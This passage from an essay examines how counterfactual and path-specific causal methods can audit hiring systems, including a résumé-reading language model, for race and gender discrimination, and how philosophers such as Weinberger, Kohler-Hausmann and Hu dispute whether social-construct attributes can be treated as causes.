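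Weinberger's alternative keeps race in the model but distinguishes it from the signals people use to detect it. The experimenter changes a signal, such as a name, to what it would have been if the applicant's race had been different. Weinberger compares this to testing whether authenticity affects the price of a painting. No one can turn a forgery into an original, but a researcher can list an original as a forgery and see what buyers offer. Originals are worth more only because people value them, but being authentic is still different from being labeled authentic. Similarly, race can be a social construct without being identical to its signals.

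Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, objects to using counterfactual tests to detect discrimination. She argues that calling an action discrimination both describes and condemns it, so no causal relation is enough to show that discrimination occurred. She imagines a society where people step off the pavement for Royals, who wear purple capes and carry sticks. Someone who studied only the effect of capes would miss the hierarchy. Weinberger agrees that a counterfactual test wouldn't explain the hierarchy or show why it is wrong. But giving an ordinary person a cape and stick would show whether pedestrians treat Royals differently, which is what an auditor wants to detect.

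The method fails when signals are too closely tied to everything else to be changed separately. After the first US presidential debate of 2016, academics restaged it with a male actor copying Hillary Clinton's words and gestures and a female actor copying Donald Trump's. Many in the audience disliked the male "Clinton", and some asked why he smiled so much. People judge a smile partly by the gender of the person smiling, so the production changed more than gender. Weinberger concludes that the question of how far gender caused Clinton's treatment in the debate may have no meaningful answer.

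Automated systems differ in the same way:

| System | What conveys the attribute | What an auditor can change |
|---|---|---|
| Model with race or gender as an input | one recorded field | that field |
| Language model that reads résumés | names, photos, clubs, wording | names and photos, if the rest reveals little |
| Model that scores video interviews | face, voice, dress, manner | some signals, but not independently of the others |
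| Model that uses only gaps, postcodes or spending | many correlated inputs | no signal that stands for the attribute alone |

An auditor of a system that reads résumés can replace the names and test whether a separate classifier can still predict gender from the rest of the text. If it can, the auditor has to decide which of the remaining clues to change. Weinberger notes that qualifications also convey information about race. Experimenters leave them unchanged because people wouldn't usually call it discrimination to consider qualifications in that setting.

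This reply works well for the direct path. Changing the signal while keeping the applicant's gap still identifies the 15 direct cases among every 55 rejected members of the protected group. Modularity also holds here, because one can change one input to a program without changing the others. A constructivist can still dispute the meaning of the result that the program produces.

The 12 indirect cases are harder because they depend on how gender leads to gaps outside the program. Part of that path might have its own signals. For example, a previous employer might have laid off a woman it would have kept had it believed she was a man. But if a woman left work because her family, and perhaps she herself, expected her to care for a child, no one can switch off a signal to see what she would have done otherwise.

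Díaz (2022) generalizes the idea with interventions that alter the information passing along an arrow but leave the variable at its start unchanged. He suggests them for causes no one can manipulate, such as race. This avoids having to imagine the same applicant with another race. It still requires an arrow from race to the mediator, but Hu and Kohler-Hausmann deny that such an arrow exists where the mediator is part of what race is.

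### Modelling what race consists of

In a paper on causal abstraction that also discusses the résumé experiments, Mossé and colleagues accept that race is a social construct but still model it as a cause. Causal abstraction relates a detailed model to a simpler one, as temperature summarises the motion of many molecules. Their detailed model contains lower-level features, which might include a person's name, neighbourhood and schooling, while the simpler model has a single variable for race. An alignment between the two models matches combinations of features to races.

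The simpler model is sound if changing race in it gives the same prediction as making the corresponding changes to the features. The link between race and the features that constitute it is then not a causal arrow, so the model doesn't have to treat it as a separate mechanism. Mossé and colleagues argue that modellers must therefore state their assumptions about social construction, which others can challenge on empirical or moral grounds. The three modellers in the hiring example would each be proposing a different alignment.

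Under this reply, the path through the mediator remains only for features outside the alignment, because a gap can't be both part of gender and an effect of it. If the alignment includes childcare gaps, the indirect PNS covers only the other gaps. If the alignment includes all 30 gaps, there is no indirect PNS left to measure.

An alignment also does not determine what would have happened to a particular applicant. Half the women in the example have no gap but are still women, so what constitutes gender must be a fact about the group, such as women's greater likelihood of having gaps. Changing one applicant's gender in the simpler model therefore does not determine whether she would have a gap, and the modeller has to choose her counterpart, as Hu had to choose Jamal's.

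Weinberger (2024), in *Discrimination Through the Lens of Philosophy of Science*, suggests treating separability as an idealisation. Scientists often study part of the world as if nothing outside affected it, and this works when the outside influences are small enough. Race and qualifications might be inseparable, but that possibility doesn't show that they are in a given case. For an audit, the idealisation is easy to defend inside a program with separate inputs, but much harder to defend for the decades of upbringing and work that produce an employment record.

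### From Black to white and from white to Black

Even if race is a cause that acts along separate paths, the paths don't contribute independently to the total effect. Weinberger (2022), in *Path-Specific Discrimination*, argues that a path-specific effect is the effect of a particular change in the attribute when that change passes along some paths and not others. The effect along the same path can therefore differ depending on whether the change is from Black to white or from white to Black.

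The effect along one path can depend on whether the cause is added or removed, because each change leaves the other path in a different state. Weinberger's *Path-Specific Effects* illustrates this with the contraceptive pill, which can cause thrombosis through a chemical in the blood but also lowers the risk by preventing pregnancy. A woman who doesn't take the pill might ask what would happen if she took it but her chance of pregnancy stayed what it is without the pill. A woman who takes it might ask what would have happened if she hadn't, but her chance of pregnancy had stayed what it is with the pill. The two answers differ if the pill's other effects depend on whether a woman is pregnant.

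A rejected woman with an employment gap is in the same position as the woman who takes the pill. She wants to know whether she would have passed the screen if she had been a man with the same gap. In the hiring example, the direct effect has a magnitude of 0.15 when gender is changed from woman to man and 0.12 when it is changed from man to woman. For one person, whether there is any direct effect can depend on the direction of the change, as with Alice at the Old Boys' Club Bank.

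Kawakami and Tian's direct PNS corresponds to a change away from the protected attribute and their indirect PNS to a change towards it, which is why the two add up to the total.

Before seeing any results, an auditor should choose the direction of the change based on whom the audit is about. If it concerns rejected members of the protected group, the change on both paths should be from the protected group to the comparison group, and the report should warn that the two figures don't add up to the total. The opposite direction suits an audit of how members of the comparison group would fare if the screen treated them like the protected group. With more than two groups, the report has to name both the starting and ending groups, because changing Black to white compares the applicant with a different counterpart than changing Black to Asian.

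Weinberger also raises the neglected question of whether discrimination lies in a path or in its effect. If it lies in the path, a screen that penalises women is discriminatory even when every woman who applies would have failed anyway. If it lies in the effect, which is all the PNS can measure, whether the screen is discriminatory depends on who applies and on the direction of the change.

### Who decides which paths are unfair

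Chiappa and Gillam (2018), in *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness*, present a decision-making method that removes a sensitive attribute's influence along unfair paths and keeps information that is fair to use. Someone must specify which paths are unfair.

In her 2019 essay, Hu argues that people first judge certain outcomes to be unjust and then label the causal paths to match. The labels look correct if the method's results agree with those judgements, but only because people chose them to do so. If the results disagree, people change the labels. Her example is Stuyvesant, an elite public high school in New York that admitted fewer than ten Black students. She thinks that whether this was unfair depends on what such schools are for and on the value of racial balance in them, and that causal paths add nothing to the answer.

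But people's judgements about outcomes can also depend on facts that only a causal model supplies. Someone might think employers shouldn't reject women for career gaps caused by childcare, but accept a penalty for other gaps. Rejection rates alone don't show how many rejections this person would object to. Hu accepts that causal thinking can inform such judgements.

In the hiring example, gender causes 27 rejections per 100 applicants. Of these, 15 are unfair if only the direct path is unfair, 23 if the path through childcare gaps is unfair too, and all 27 if every path is. The three modellers who disagreed about what gender is got these same figures for the direct PNS. A constructivist who counts childcare gaps as part of gender and a causal modeller who counts them as an unfair effect of gender would therefore object to the same 23 rejections. They would disagree about whether 8 of those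 are direct, which matters mainly under rules that treat direct effects differently, such as the law on disparate treatment.

Kohler-Hausmann says that a theory of discrimination needs an account of the social meanings that make up a category, and a moral theory of what is fair in the setting. An estimate of the PNS contains neither, and a causal modeller has no special authority to supply them. The law settles the status of only some paths. A company that pays for an audit has an interest in classifying disparities as fair, so someone also accountable to the applicants, such as a regulator, should make the classification. If the auditor then publishes a figure for every path, an applicant who lost a job over a career break for childcare can see that her path was classified as fair and dispute the classification.
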